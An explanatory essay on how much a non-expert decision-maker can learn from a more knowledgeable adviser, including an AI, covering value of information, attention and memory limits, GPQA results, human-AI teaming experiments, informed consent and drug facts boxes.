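# How much a person can be taught before a decision: limits of attention, expertise and time when an AI knows more

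## What it means to inform someone well enough to decide

A person makes an informed decision when they know enough about the options to pick the one that best serves their own aims. Getting someone to that point is an old problem wherever one party knows much more than another, as with a surgeon and a patient, a lawyer and a client, or a civil servant and a minister. AI has made this harder because an AI system can know far more about a question than the person it serves, and can write proposals faster than that person can read them. Researchers disagree about how much of the important information the person can absorb in the time available, and about whether that share falls as AI improves.

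The *principal* is the person or body with the right to make a decision, and on whose behalf any adviser acts. The *expert* is the party, human or AI, that knows more about the decision than the principal does. For example, a couple buying a house may rely on a surveyor who knows how damp travels through brick, how to date a crack, and how that type of roof ages. The couple need hardly any of this knowledge. Once they learn that the roof will need replacing within two years at a cost of 20,000, they can lower their offer or walk away, just as they would if they had trained as surveyors. A principal can therefore know far less than the expert and still know enough to make the choice they would make with the expert's knowledge.

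People can choose better without understanding more. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people watched for problems in a fast-moving scene with the help of AI alerts. Those who got the better-designed alerts detected 7.3 percentage points more of the problems and responded sooner on average, but their accounts of the scene afterwards were not reliably more accurate. That is good enough for a momentary choice, but someone who needs to use that understanding in the next decision may need a different kind of help.

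### What a fact is worth

*Decision-relevant knowledge* is knowledge that could change which option the principal should choose, given the principal's own aims. Decision theorists measure it by the *value of information*, which is how much better the principal's choice is expected to be with a piece of information than without it:

value of information = expected value of the best choice with the information − expected value of the best choice without it

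In symbols, V = E_i[ max_a E(u | a, i) ] − max_a E(u | a), where *a* ranges over the options, *i* over the things the principal might learn, and *u* is how good the result is by the principal's own standards. The first term is the expected value of *u* when the principal learns *i* and then picks the best option for that case, and the second is the expected value when the principal has to pick a single option for all cases.

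Suppose option A pays 60 for certain, and option B pays 100 or 0 with equal chance. Without further information, B is worth 50 on average, so the principal takes A and gets 60. Now suppose the principal can learn what B will pay before choosing. Half the time B will pay 100, and the principal takes it. The other half B will pay 0, and the principal takes A for 60. The average is now 80, so the information is worth 20.

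By contrast, learning whether B's good outcome pays 95 or 105 would not change the principal's choice. B is worth 47.5 on average if the good outcome pays 95 and 52.5 if it pays 105. Both are less than 60, so the principal takes A. A principal who already knows that B will turn out well takes B in either case, since 95 and 105 are both more than 60. The fact is therefore worth nothing to the decision, even if a team of analysts spent a year establishing it.

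Its worth depends on the alternatives, however. If A paid 50 instead of 60, knowing whether the good outcome was 95 or 105 would determine the choice, and the fact would be worth 1.25. The value of a fact also depends on the principal's aims. A principal who needs at least 90, and to whom 60 is no better than nothing, would take B either way, so the fact that was worth 20 would be worth nothing. Attitudes to risk complicate the subtraction too. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* notes that analysts who take risk into account have measured the value either as a gain in expected utility or as the most the principal should pay for the information.

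It is hard to say in advance what a principal should be taught, because working out which facts matter takes both the expert's knowledge of the facts and the principal's knowledge of the aims. This also explains why a recommendation is a poor substitute for a fact. In the example, "take B" and "B will pay 100" lead to the same choice, but the principal can combine only the second with things the expert has never heard of, such as a debt that falls due next week.

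*Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) recommends that scientists who work with AI be similarly selective. Checking everything an AI system produces would bring research to a halt, so the paper proposes "decision gates". Before each consequential step, someone examines the claims that step depends on and either settles the remaining doubts or accepts them openly. Other claims can be checked later.

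### Attention, background and time

The principal's attention, expertise and time each limit how much of the expert's knowledge can inform the choice. Any one of them can be the obstacle even when the other two are sufficient.

*Attention* is what a person can read and hold in mind. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. At that average, someone reading for three hours without pausing to think would cover about 43,000 words, the length of a short book. Holding the material in mind is harder still. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the two best-known estimates of how much people can hold, George Miller's of about seven items and Nelson Cowan's of about four meaningful chunks, and adds that the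 number varies with the material. Someone who understands every clause of a long contract and has no deadline may still be unable to weigh forty interlocking clauses against one another.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour uses information at about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. Their example is a fast typist, who types two words a second at five characters a word. Each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. By the same conversion, Brysbaert's readers take in about 20 bits a second. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, whose objection appears in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), hold that the limit applies to deliberate thought and not to the unconscious control of movement. Weighing advice requires deliberate thought,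 so that exception hardly matters here. A better reason for caution is that naming the better of two options takes only one bit, so the slow rate is an obstacle only when the principal needs the reasons as well as the verdict.

The remedy for scarce attention is to send less information. *Attention and Organizations*, by Jonaityte and Warglien, quotes the economist Herbert Simon's 1971 remark that a wealth of information creates "a poverty of attention". According to a summary on the website Garden Patch, Simon's answer was filtering, in which a well-designed part of an organisation takes in more than it passes on. For advice, this means *compression*, or reducing what an expert knows to a short message that leads the principal to the same choice as the full knowledge would. A person has to read at least some of a page to find out that it is worthless, so free information can hurt in practice,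 even though in theory the principal can ignore it.

The *expertise gap* is the background a principal lacks and would need to follow the expert's reasons. Most people could spend a free month on a two-page proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics and still not understand it. In *How Much Knowledge Is Too Little?* (2019), O'Reilly, Wang and Sabatini looked for the point at which missing background becomes a barrier. They gave 3,534 high school students a test of background knowledge about ecology and then a reading test on the subject. Below a certain level, more knowledge was associated with only slightly better comprehension (a coefficient of 0.18), but above it the relation was strong (0.81). The study covered one school subject and did not involve teaching, so it cannot show that raising a student above the threshold would improve comprehension. It does suggest that a little background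 may help very little if a principal starts far below the threshold. More hopefully, some words, including "ecosystem" and "habitat", mattered more than others in predicting the threshold, and software could identify them.

People who lack expertise need to be taught in the right order, which can conflict with summarising to save their attention. A summary leaves out steps that a novice may need. Background knowledge also changes how much a person can hold in mind at once. The digits 911 007 101 123 make four chunks for a reader who recognises an emergency number and a fictional spy, and more for a reader who does not.

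The remaining limit is the *deadline*. An engineer may understand a valve thoroughly and have only one short question about it, but if the test takes three days and the decision is due tomorrow, the answer will come too late. More time, an earlier start or more people to share the work would help, but a clearer explanation would not. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, an essay on supervising AI systems, treats time as the central difficulty. It argues that people could eventually understand almost any single action of an AI system, but that doing this for many actions would take prohibitively long. The essay distinguishes low throughput, where reviewers cannot get through enough cases on their budget, from high latency, where each verdict arrives too late to be useful. Adding reviewers who work in parallel would raise throughput but may do little for latency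 if a single review is slow.

In practice, these limits affect one another. Celik and Al-Hashimi point out that checking a claim may take a specialist a few minutes and a beginner several days, and that a scientist trained in a different subject may be unable to check it at all. A deadline that leaves one principal plenty of time can therefore be impossible for another to meet. It is still useful to ask which limit is the obstacle, because an extra day won't help someone who lacks two years of training.

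### Acting without informing the principal

When the principal can't be informed well enough to decide, there are other ways to act on what the expert knows. *Verification* means establishing that an answer is right without understanding why. *Deference* means letting the expert decide, without following or checking the reasons. *Idealisation* means acting on what the principal would want if better informed, without informing them. Some procedures mix teaching with checking. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks one.

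How much weight these substitutes have to bear depends on how far informing can go.

### Whether the part that matters can be taught

Some researchers hold that people usually need only a small part of the available information to decide well. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed Californians who faced five complicated ballot initiatives on insurance reform. Badly informed voters with access to a certain kind of widely available shortcut voted much as relatively well-informed voters did. In remarks carried by Newswise (1998), Lupia and Mathew McCubbins later argued more generally that a reasoned choice requires the ability to predict the consequences of one's actions, and that people can do this without full information. Decision aids, which set out the options for patients, are based on a similar hope. However, the California study used the behavior of better-informed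 voters as its benchmark, and those voters may have been wrong as well.

Others in this camp expect AI to do the teaching. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model track what its user knows and finds confusing over a long conversation, and pitch its explanations just beyond what the user could manage alone. They want people to learn concepts that no human yet has, instead of falling further behind the models. Their examples are hypothetical and they report no trial. They also concede that the method may not suit high-stakes uses where a model might be deceptive.

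The evidence on whether machine-written explanations teach is mixed. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a demanding test of whether people can solve problems after the lesson that they could not solve before. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) describes earlier successes, including one in which hand-crafted explanations of a program's learned rules taught people a winning strategy for a small game. It concluded that explanations written by the language models of 2025 were not yet good enough to teach people a strategy. A principal can fail a test like that and still choose well, because choosing well requires less than being able to do the expert's work.

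The other camp doubts that even this smaller amount can be taught in time when the choice is technical and the stakes are high. John Wentworth's essay *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* is about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. It opens with a comic sketch in which a client asks for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. Wentworth argues that the main obstacle is the client's ignorance, which hiring a better expert does not remove. Clients need some expertise to tell a real expert from a confident fraud, and if they cannot see that the work has failed, they will not know to correct it. The argument also applies to Lupia's voters, because a shortcut helps only those who can tell whom to trust.

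Wentworth recommends that the client learn more, and he expects partial knowledge to bring partial benefit. The ecology study gives some reason to doubt that the first bit of learning helps. A reviewer of Wentworth's essay objects that validating an idea is easier than coming up with it, so a client can benefit from work they could never have done themselves. This objection is strong when the client can judge how good a proposal is without knowing what the best one would be, but weaker when a bad proposal looks just like a good one.

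Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, argues that mathematical understanding is a practised form of judgment that takes years to build, and compares learning it from recordings to attempting open-heart surgery after watching videos. When an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026, specialists had to discuss, simplify and improve the argument before other mathematicians could absorb it. Park writes that questioning an AI system's recommendation is already difficult and will get harder as systems improve. The Erdős case shows how much work it can take even specialists to follow the reasons, but it is less informative about a principal who needs only the conclusion.

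It is harder to settle whether the distance grows as AI improves. A more capable system may be better at teaching and at picking out the one fact that matters, but it also produces more to understand. Celik and Al-Hashimi describe how OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts while mathematicians were still digesting its long manuscript on the Navier–Stokes equations, published a month before. Deadlines may also tighten. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, warns that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years and bring hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), concludes that avoiding deference will become "increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible" on more and more decisions. His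 conclusion is partly about delay, since even a principal who could learn everything needed might lose out to a rival who did not stop to learn.

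## Skilled outsiders answering graduate science questions

A test built for AI systems provides some of the most direct evidence on how far a person can get with a short period of study. In *GPQA* (2023), David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues set out to write science questions that people can't answer by searching the web. The questions were meant for research on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. To check that the questions were hard enough, they tested them on highly educated people trained in other fields.

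The set has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The writers had or were working towards doctorates in the subject. Another specialist answered each question, the writer revised it using their feedback, and a second specialist answered the revised version. Three people with similar training in a different field then tried it. These outsiders could use the whole web except for AI assistants, and they spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. They got 34% right, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Specialists in the field got 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they later acknowledged.

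These scores can be roughly corrected for guessing. Someone who knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and picks at random from the four options on the rest will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on average. By this formula, the outsiders' score of 34% means they knew about 12% of the answers, and the specialists' 65% means they knew about 53%. The correction is crude because someone who can rule out two of the options will beat chance without knowing the answer.

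The outsiders' score is low partly by design. The writers earned bonuses for questions that specialists got right and outsiders got wrong, so the set leaves out the many questions in these subjects that a quick search could answer. The experiment also didn't measure how outsiders scored before they started searching. If they would have scored 25%, the half hour of searching raised their score by nine percentage points. If they already knew a few of the answers, it raised their score by less.

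### Four things at a time

The outsiders knew how to study and had plenty of sources, so the main thing they lacked was background knowledge. Experiments on memory suggest how this lack can lead to wrong answers.

In his 2001 review, *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory*, Nelson Cowan estimated that people can hold about four chunks in mind. The review covers experiments that keep people from rehearsing or grouping the items. In one such experiment, Steven Luck and Edward Vogel (1997) showed people up to twelve coloured squares for a tenth of a second. About a second later the squares reappeared, and people had to say whether one had changed colour. They made almost no errors with three squares or fewer, and did steadily worse from four upwards.

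Working out how several things depend on one another is harder than remembering them. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, Graeme Halford, Rosemary Baker and colleagues (2005) gave 30 academics and graduate students graphs to interpret. A simple problem might ask whether people's preference for fresh cake over frozen cake is stronger for chocolate than for carrot. Harder problems made the comparison depend on more variables, such as whether the cake has icing. Accuracy and speed fell between three variables and four, and with five variables the participants did no better than chance. The experimenters designed the problems so that people couldn't split them into easier parts. Scientists often can split a problem, by working on paper or naming an intermediate result, so the limit applies to a single step of reasoning rather than a whole problem.

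Experts get around the limit by storing familiar patterns as single units, which psychologists call *chunking*. Suppose a question depends on what forms when someone heats a simple aldehyde with a base. An outsider who looks this up has to keep track of a hydrogen atom near the carbon–oxygen double bond, the base that removes it, the ion left behind, the second molecule the ion attacks, and the water that leaves at the end. An organic chemist recognises an aldol condensation, which takes up one place in memory and leaves the others free for whatever is unusual about the question.

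William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973) measured the effect in *Perception in Chess*. A master, a good amateur and a beginner each looked at a chess position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it. With positions from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. The master's advantage disappeared when the pieces were scattered at random. The master's memory was apparently no larger than the beginner's, but each item in it held several pieces. The study had only three players, though later experiments have repeated the main result. Simon and Kevin Gilmartin estimated that a master has learned between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns. Someone who learned one pattern a minute and forgot none would learn only 30 in half an hour.

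These patterns are also of little use outside the subject in which a person learned them. In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill*, Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980) trained a student to repeat strings of digits. After about 230 hours of practice, he could repeat 79 digits instead of 7, largely by treating them as running times, since he was a keen runner. When the experimenters switched to letters, he could remember only about six. This may help explain why a doctorate in one science helped so little with questions in another.

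### What fits into thirty minutes

At Brysbaert's average of 238 words a minute, someone who reads for 30 minutes without a break covers about 7,100 words. The slower end of his range gives 5,250 and the faster end 9,000. But those speeds are for ordinary non-fiction. Ronald Carver, who studied how college students adjust their reading speed to their purpose, put reading to learn at about 200 words a minute and reading to memorise at about 138. Half an hour at those speeds covers 6,000 and 4,100 words, and any time spent searching leaves less for reading.

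A 30-page textbook chapter, at 400 words a page, has 12,000 words and takes 50 minutes to read at the average speed, or almost an hour and a half at the speed for memorising. The chapter also relies on earlier ones. If the answer is in chapter 20 and the chapters are equally long, reading that far takes about 17 hours at the average speed, without doing any exercises.

Most of those pages are irrelevant to the question. A specialist might be able to point to two paragraphs that settle it, which the outsider could read in a minute. Without the specialist, the outsider doesn't know which paragraphs to look for and may not recognise them. Limited time is therefore a serious obstacle only for someone who has to find the relevant part alone, as the GPQA outsiders did.

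The budget can also be expressed in bits. At Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits a second, half an hour carries 18,000 bits. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this rate measures how quickly a person removes uncertainty about the outcome of a task, given the actions open to them. The rate is far below the roughly one billion bits a second that Zheng and Meister attribute to the senses.

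Other estimates are higher and depend on how researchers count bits. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* puts reading at 28 to 45 bits a second and speech at about 39. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to measure how predictable each word was in recorded English conversations, and got only 13 bits a second. A listener who predicts the words better than the model would get fewer bits from them, so 13 is an upper bound for conversation of that kind.

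By these estimates, a person can process between 18,000 and 81,000 bits in half an hour. Choosing one of four options takes only two bits, so the outsiders' difficulty was knowing which information to look for and how to use it.

### Years of training

Learning the patterns that experts use takes much longer than an afternoon. Simon and Chase observed in 1973 that hardly anyone had become a chess grandmaster with less than about a decade of intense play. Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer (1993) asked violinists at a Berlin music academy how much they had practised alone. By age 18, the best group had averaged about 7,400 hours, and students training to be music teachers about 3,400.

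Hours of practice poorly predict how good a particular person will be. When Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald (2014) pooled 88 studies, differences in deliberate practice accounted for 26% of the variation in performance in games, 21% in music and only 4% in education. Some people learn far faster than others, and some never reach the highest level however much they practise. So it is hard to say how much teaching a given principal would need, but nothing in these studies suggests that a novice could catch up in days.

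Training for research has become longer. As a field accumulates results, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything, which the economist Benjamin Jones calls the "burden of knowledge." In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), he studied Nobel Prize winners and famous inventors. Their average age when they did their celebrated work rose by about six years over the twentieth century. Part of this could reflect an older workforce, so Jones estimated how productive people were at each age. By his estimate, they began producing major ideas about eight years later in life at the end of the century than at the start, and didn't make up for it by being more productive after early middle age.

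Ordinary inventors show a similar pattern. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), Jones found that the age at which American inventors received their first patent was rising by roughly 0.6 years a decade. They were also specialising more and working in larger teams, as one would expect if each person could master a shrinking share of the knowledge needed for an invention.

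Longer training could have other causes, such as a shortage of permanent jobs or employers who ask for more qualifications. The history of physics gives some support to Jones's explanation. He and Bruce Weinberg (2011) found that physicists did their prize-winning work at younger ages during the quantum revolution of the 1920s and 1930s, when much of the older theory mattered less, and at older ages afterwards. So the distance to the frontier can shrink when a new theory replaces a lot of old material, although it grew over the century as a whole.

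Jones measured how long it takes to contribute to a field, but a principal needs to know less than that to make a choice. The GPQA questions fall short of the research frontier, since their writers already knew the answers. A principal judging a new result would start further behind than the outsiders in that experiment.

### Better answers with AI

AI models overtook the specialists on this test within three years. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026). By December 2025, leading models scored between 87% and 93.8%, based on developers' figures collected in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% in the independent test results on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page. The Turkish broadcaster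 TRT Haber reports in *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* that Artificial Analysis has removed the test from its overall index because it is saturated.

These recent scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that the specialists answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. GPT-6 Astra got about seven of them wrong. Artificial Analysis lists the human scores of 65% and 34% beside the models' results, but those come from the larger collection. Three outsiders tried each question, and at least two of them were wrong on each question in the subset, so the outsiders averaged at most one in three on it.

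Someone who knows no science could now score about 96% by copying a model's answers. Experiments with earlier models suggest that people who talk to an AI system often do worse than they would by copying its answers. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) gave online workers multiple-choice questions to answer alone or with a chatbot's help. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested 192 people without specialist knowledge on two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew that the chatbot was usually but not always right.

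| Questions | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual physics (Chang and colleagues, GPT-4o) | 55% | 84% | 97% |
| High school mathematics (same study) | 41% | 70% | 85% |
| College mathematics (same study) | 28% | 52% | 73% |
| Law, medicine and Lojban (Recchia and colleagues) | 55% | 71% | 75% |

In all these subjects, people answered much better with the chatbot's help, but the chatbot did better still on its own. Moral scenarios were an exception in the study by Chang and colleagues. There, people alone did about as well as GPT-4o alone, and people with GPT-4o scored slightly higher than either, though the differences were not statistically significant.

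Part of the loss came from how people asked. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which the participant ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right when given the full text. Participants couldn't paste the question in, so they had to put it in their own words. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations. In the others it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the person had asked a slightly different question or left out something the problem depended on. Someone who lacks background may not know which details an adviser needs.

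In the study by Recchia and colleagues, much of the improvement came from deference. Each of the 192 participants faced one question on which the chatbot's original answer was wrong. Only 72 of them, or 38%, chose the right answer, which is worse than tossing a coin. In 20 of those 72 cases, the chatbot had supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, about one in five of all 192 cases, participants overcame the error through their own questioning, by drawing out contradictions or piecing the answer together by asking in several ways. A possible £6 bonus made no detectable difference.

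An earlier experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) was more encouraging, since people working with a model did better than people alone or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy beats the model only while people can answer questions that the model can't, and on GPQA questions that advantage has almost gone.

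### Better answers without better understanding

Researchers measure learning by testing people again after taking the AI away. The experiment closest in length to GPQA's half hour is in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). It gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay, with AI allowed in half of the sessions. All the students then answered five multiple-choice questions without AI. Students who had studied without AI averaged 56.3%, and access to AI raised this by 7.2 percentage points, or about a third of one question. On another unaided test a week later, students who had studied without AI averaged 50.0%, and the gain from access was 3.9 points.

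The students did learn, but the test was much easier than GPQA. They had an introductory text that takes about five minutes to read, and the questions covered key facts and basic mechanisms. Students who used AI mainly to explain things kept their gains, while those who had it write for them did not. But the students chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A later section covers AI tutoring.

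The gap between answering well and understanding was wider in an experiment on business problems. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from a boss by diagnosing a problem and proposing a solution. AI raised the scores of less educated participants by 1.24 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread) and those of more educated participants by 0.83. Participants then answered follow-up questions, without AI, about the cause of the problem and the details of the case. Less educated participants who had used AI scored only 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't, and the more educated group's gain was too small to be statistically significant. Participants did substantially better on the follow-up only when they had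 combined heavy use of AI with sustained effort of their own.

Using AI can also leave people less able to work without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that would give the solution on request. The experimenters then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems, and the people who had used it did worse on them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a similar result for software engineers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those who learned it with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz about it, and those who delegated the work to the AI tended to score lowest.

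People may not notice how little they have learned. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) tested people on a game scored in discs, first with AI help and then without. Without help, they held only a quarter of a disc more per game than people who had never had it, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who had done best with the AI tended to do worse without it. Yet after playing unassisted, the people who had used AI rated their own success significantly higher than the others did. A principal with the same misplaced confidence might stop asking questions too early.

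## Patients choosing a treatment

The people who tried the GPQA questions had to find the relevant facts on their own, but a patient choosing a treatment can get them from a doctor. Researchers have tested how well this works in hundreds of studies, which makes it the best-studied attempt to condense expert knowledge for a non-expert who has to make a decision.

### What people understand when they consent

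Much of the evidence comes from clinical trials, because people have to give informed consent before taking part. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, pooled 103 studies that checked what participants, or parents who had consented for a child, had understood. The items included randomisation, which means that chance decides which treatment each person gets, and placebo, a dummy treatment that researchers use for comparison.

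| What participants understood | Share |
|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% |
| The possible benefits | 74.0% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% |
| Other treatment was available if they withdrew | 64.1% |
| The study was comparing treatments | 62.9% |
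| Success was uncertain | 62.4% |
| At least one risk, by name | 54.9% |
| Placebo | 53.3% |
| Randomisation | 52.1% |

Most people knew that they could refuse to join the trial or leave it, but only about half understood how it would assign their treatment. Someone who doesn't know about randomisation may believe that a doctor chose the treatment to suit them, and might not join if they knew otherwise. Other gaps may be harmless, such as misunderstanding confidentiality rules that wouldn't affect the patient's decision to join. The studies measured knowledge, so they can't show how many people would have chosen differently if they had understood more.

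The scores also depend on how researchers asked. Some used questionnaires and others interviews, and they questioned people anywhere from immediately after consent to several years later. When people had to answer in their own words, fewer could explain the study's purpose, say that taking part was voluntary or name a risk. Tam and colleagues suspect that closed questions overstate understanding, because people can pick a plausible answer from a list.

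Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed 14 questionnaire studies and found that the share of participants who understood randomisation ranged from 10% to 96%. In a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, 85% of urban participants but only 21% of rural ones knew that taking part was voluntary. People also overestimated their own understanding. Among rheumatology patients in Argentina, 51% rated their knowledge of the study as high, but only 14% scored high when tested.

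Understanding didn't improve over the 30 years that Tam and colleagues covered. They suggest that it may have reached a ceiling, trials may have become more complicated, researchers may not have tried hard enough, or the data may have been too sparse to show a gain. A ceiling seems unlikely, since they also cite a meta-analysis in which better consent forms and longer discussions raised understanding, though multimedia presentations did not.

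### Building a decision aid

A *decision aid* includes only what helps a patient make a particular choice, whereas a consent form describes a study or a procedure. The aid may be a leaflet, a video or a web page. The best-known one-page version is the drug facts box, which the American doctors Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin designed. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) uses the example of Abilify, an antipsychotic that doctors also prescribe for depression when an antidepressant hasn't worked well enough.

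The writer of the aid first states the decision, who faces it and what their options are. *Developing and user-testing Decision boxes to facilitate shared decision making*, a plan for one-page summaries in family medicine, starts this way, then covers the benefits and harms of each option in equal detail. For Abilify, the decision faces adults who are still depressed while taking an antidepressant. They can add Abilify or continue without it, and the aid should list both options even though no company advertises the second.

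The next job is to find the outcomes that differ between the options. If the outcomes matter to the patient independently of one another, then:

advantage of option A over option B = sum over outcomes of (probability under A − probability under B) × (value of the outcome to the patient)

The writer can leave out an outcome that is equally likely under both treatments, however serious it is, because it doesn't affect the comparison between them. A small difference in the chance of a headache matters little, but a small difference in the chance of death may matter a lot, so the writer has to include it. This rule applies the earlier idea of the value of information to editing.

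The writer then looks up the probabilities and sets them side by side. For American drugs, the best source is often the review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves them. These reviews cover the main trials but are typically hundreds of pages long. Reading 300 pages would take more than eight hours at 400 words a page and Brysbaert's average reading speed. Understanding much of the text also requires knowledge of statistics and pharmacology.

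The Abilify box summarizes the two six-week trials that the FDA based its approval on. On average, patients who added the drug improved by 3 points more on a 60-point depression scale than those who added a placebo. For every 100 patients, 11 more had a clinically important response with the drug than with the placebo, 21 more developed akathisia (a severe inability to keep still) and 4 more gained a substantial amount of weight. The box also lists a small increase in suicidal thoughts among young adults, and uncommon side effects that can kill.

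The decision also depends on how much these outcomes matter to the patient, which no review can establish. If we consider only response and restlessness (akathisia), adding Abilify is worthwhile when 11 responses matter more to the patient than 21 cases of akathisia, so one response has to matter more than about 1.9 times as much as one case. Someone too depressed to work may feel that a response matters ten times as much, while a long-distance driver with milder symptoms may feel that it matters less than the restlessness. These two patients can make opposite decisions from the same information and both be right.

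The Abilify advertisement that Schwartz and Woloshin examined gave no figures on how well the drug worked, and it listed akathisia among milder complaints such as headache and nausea.

### Turning percentages into people

Even accurate figures can mislead. An advertisement for Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, claimed that it cut the risk of stroke by nearly half. Over four years, about 2.8% of people had a stroke without the drug and 1.5% with it. (The article by Schwartz and Woloshin accidentally swaps the two figures.) So of every 1,000 people who take Lipitor, 13 are spared a stroke, 15 have one anyway, and 972 wouldn't have had one even without the drug.

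"Nearly half" is the *relative* risk reduction, 13 out of 28. The *absolute* reduction is 13 out of 1,000. If the risk without the drug were ten times smaller, the advertiser could still have said "nearly half", but the drug would have prevented a stroke in only about one person in 1,000. A patient weighing side effects needs the absolute figure, because people who would never have had a stroke can also get the side effects.

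Test results are harder because they combine several percentages. Suppose that 1% of the women who attend breast screening have cancer. The mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer, and also for 9.6% of women without it. A woman who gets a positive result wants to know how likely it is that she has cancer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

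P(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, proposed replacing the percentages with *natural frequencies*, counts of people from a single imagined group. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* sets out the mammogram problem in this form. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, 950 also test positive. So 80 of the 1,030 women who test positive have cancer, or about 7.8%. Of the 8,970 women who test negative, 20 have cancer, or about one in 450.

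The counts make the calculation easier because they already include how rare the disease is. Healthy women outnumber women with cancer by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among healthy women produces most of the positive results. If a leaflet instead gave each rate out of 100 ("80 out of 100 women with cancer, about 10 out of 100 without"), readers would have to account for the rarity themselves, which people tend to forget to do.

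*The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* reports that 48% of participants in the 1995 experiments got the right answer with natural frequencies and 22% with probabilities. In a later meta-analysis, cited in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018), natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers only from 4% to 24%. In the 2018 paper's own experiment, many participants converted the natural frequencies back into probabilities, probably because school had taught them to calculate that way, and then could not work through the harder formula.

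Training can help a lot. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that 21% of 160 gynaecologists correctly worked out what a positive mammogram meant, and 87% did after learning to translate percentages into natural frequencies. The first figure is worrying because patients rely on these experts. But patients don't need to do the calculation themselves, since a leaflet can tell them that about 8 in 100 women with a positive mammogram have cancer.

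### Trials of facts boxes

Schwartz, Woloshin and Gilbert Welch ran two national randomised trials of the boxes in 2009. In one, 231 people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs under invented names, along with either a facts box for each drug or the usual page of small print. One drug was clearly better, and 68% of people with the boxes chose it, compared with 31% of those with the small print. Wiencke, in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*, adds that 70% of the facts box group recognised that this drug was a lot more effective, compared with 8% of the others.

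The other trial was about drugs that prevent heart disease. With a facts box, 72% of people correctly identified how much one drug lowered the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of people without the box. Of those without it, 65% overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more. A few lines of data were enough to correct this error, and readers didn't need to know how the drugs work.

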